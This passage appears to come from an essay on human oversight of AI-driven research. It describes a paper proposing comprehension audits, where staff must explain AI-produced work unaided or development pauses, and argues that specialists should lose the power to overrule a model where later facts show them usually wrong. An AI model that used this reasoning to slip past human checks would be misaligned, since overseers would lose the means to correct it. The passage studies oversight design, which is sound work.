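Specialists can also lose the ability to check a model's work well before it knows more than they do. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* argues that the volume of AI output will overwhelm reviewers first. It quotes an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". The paper proposes that independent auditors pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, development of that piece stops until they can. Failing such an audit would show that the human approval behind the work meant very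 little, though passing wouldn't prove that the work is right.

Once later facts show that the specialists are usually wrong when they disagree with the model on some kind of question, the developer should stop letting them overrule it there. Their objections may still help decide which answers to test by experiment. If the model is wrong on 5% of all answers and on 40% of those a specialist objects to, most of her objections are wrong, but testing an answer she objects to is eight times as likely to find an error as testing one chosen at random.
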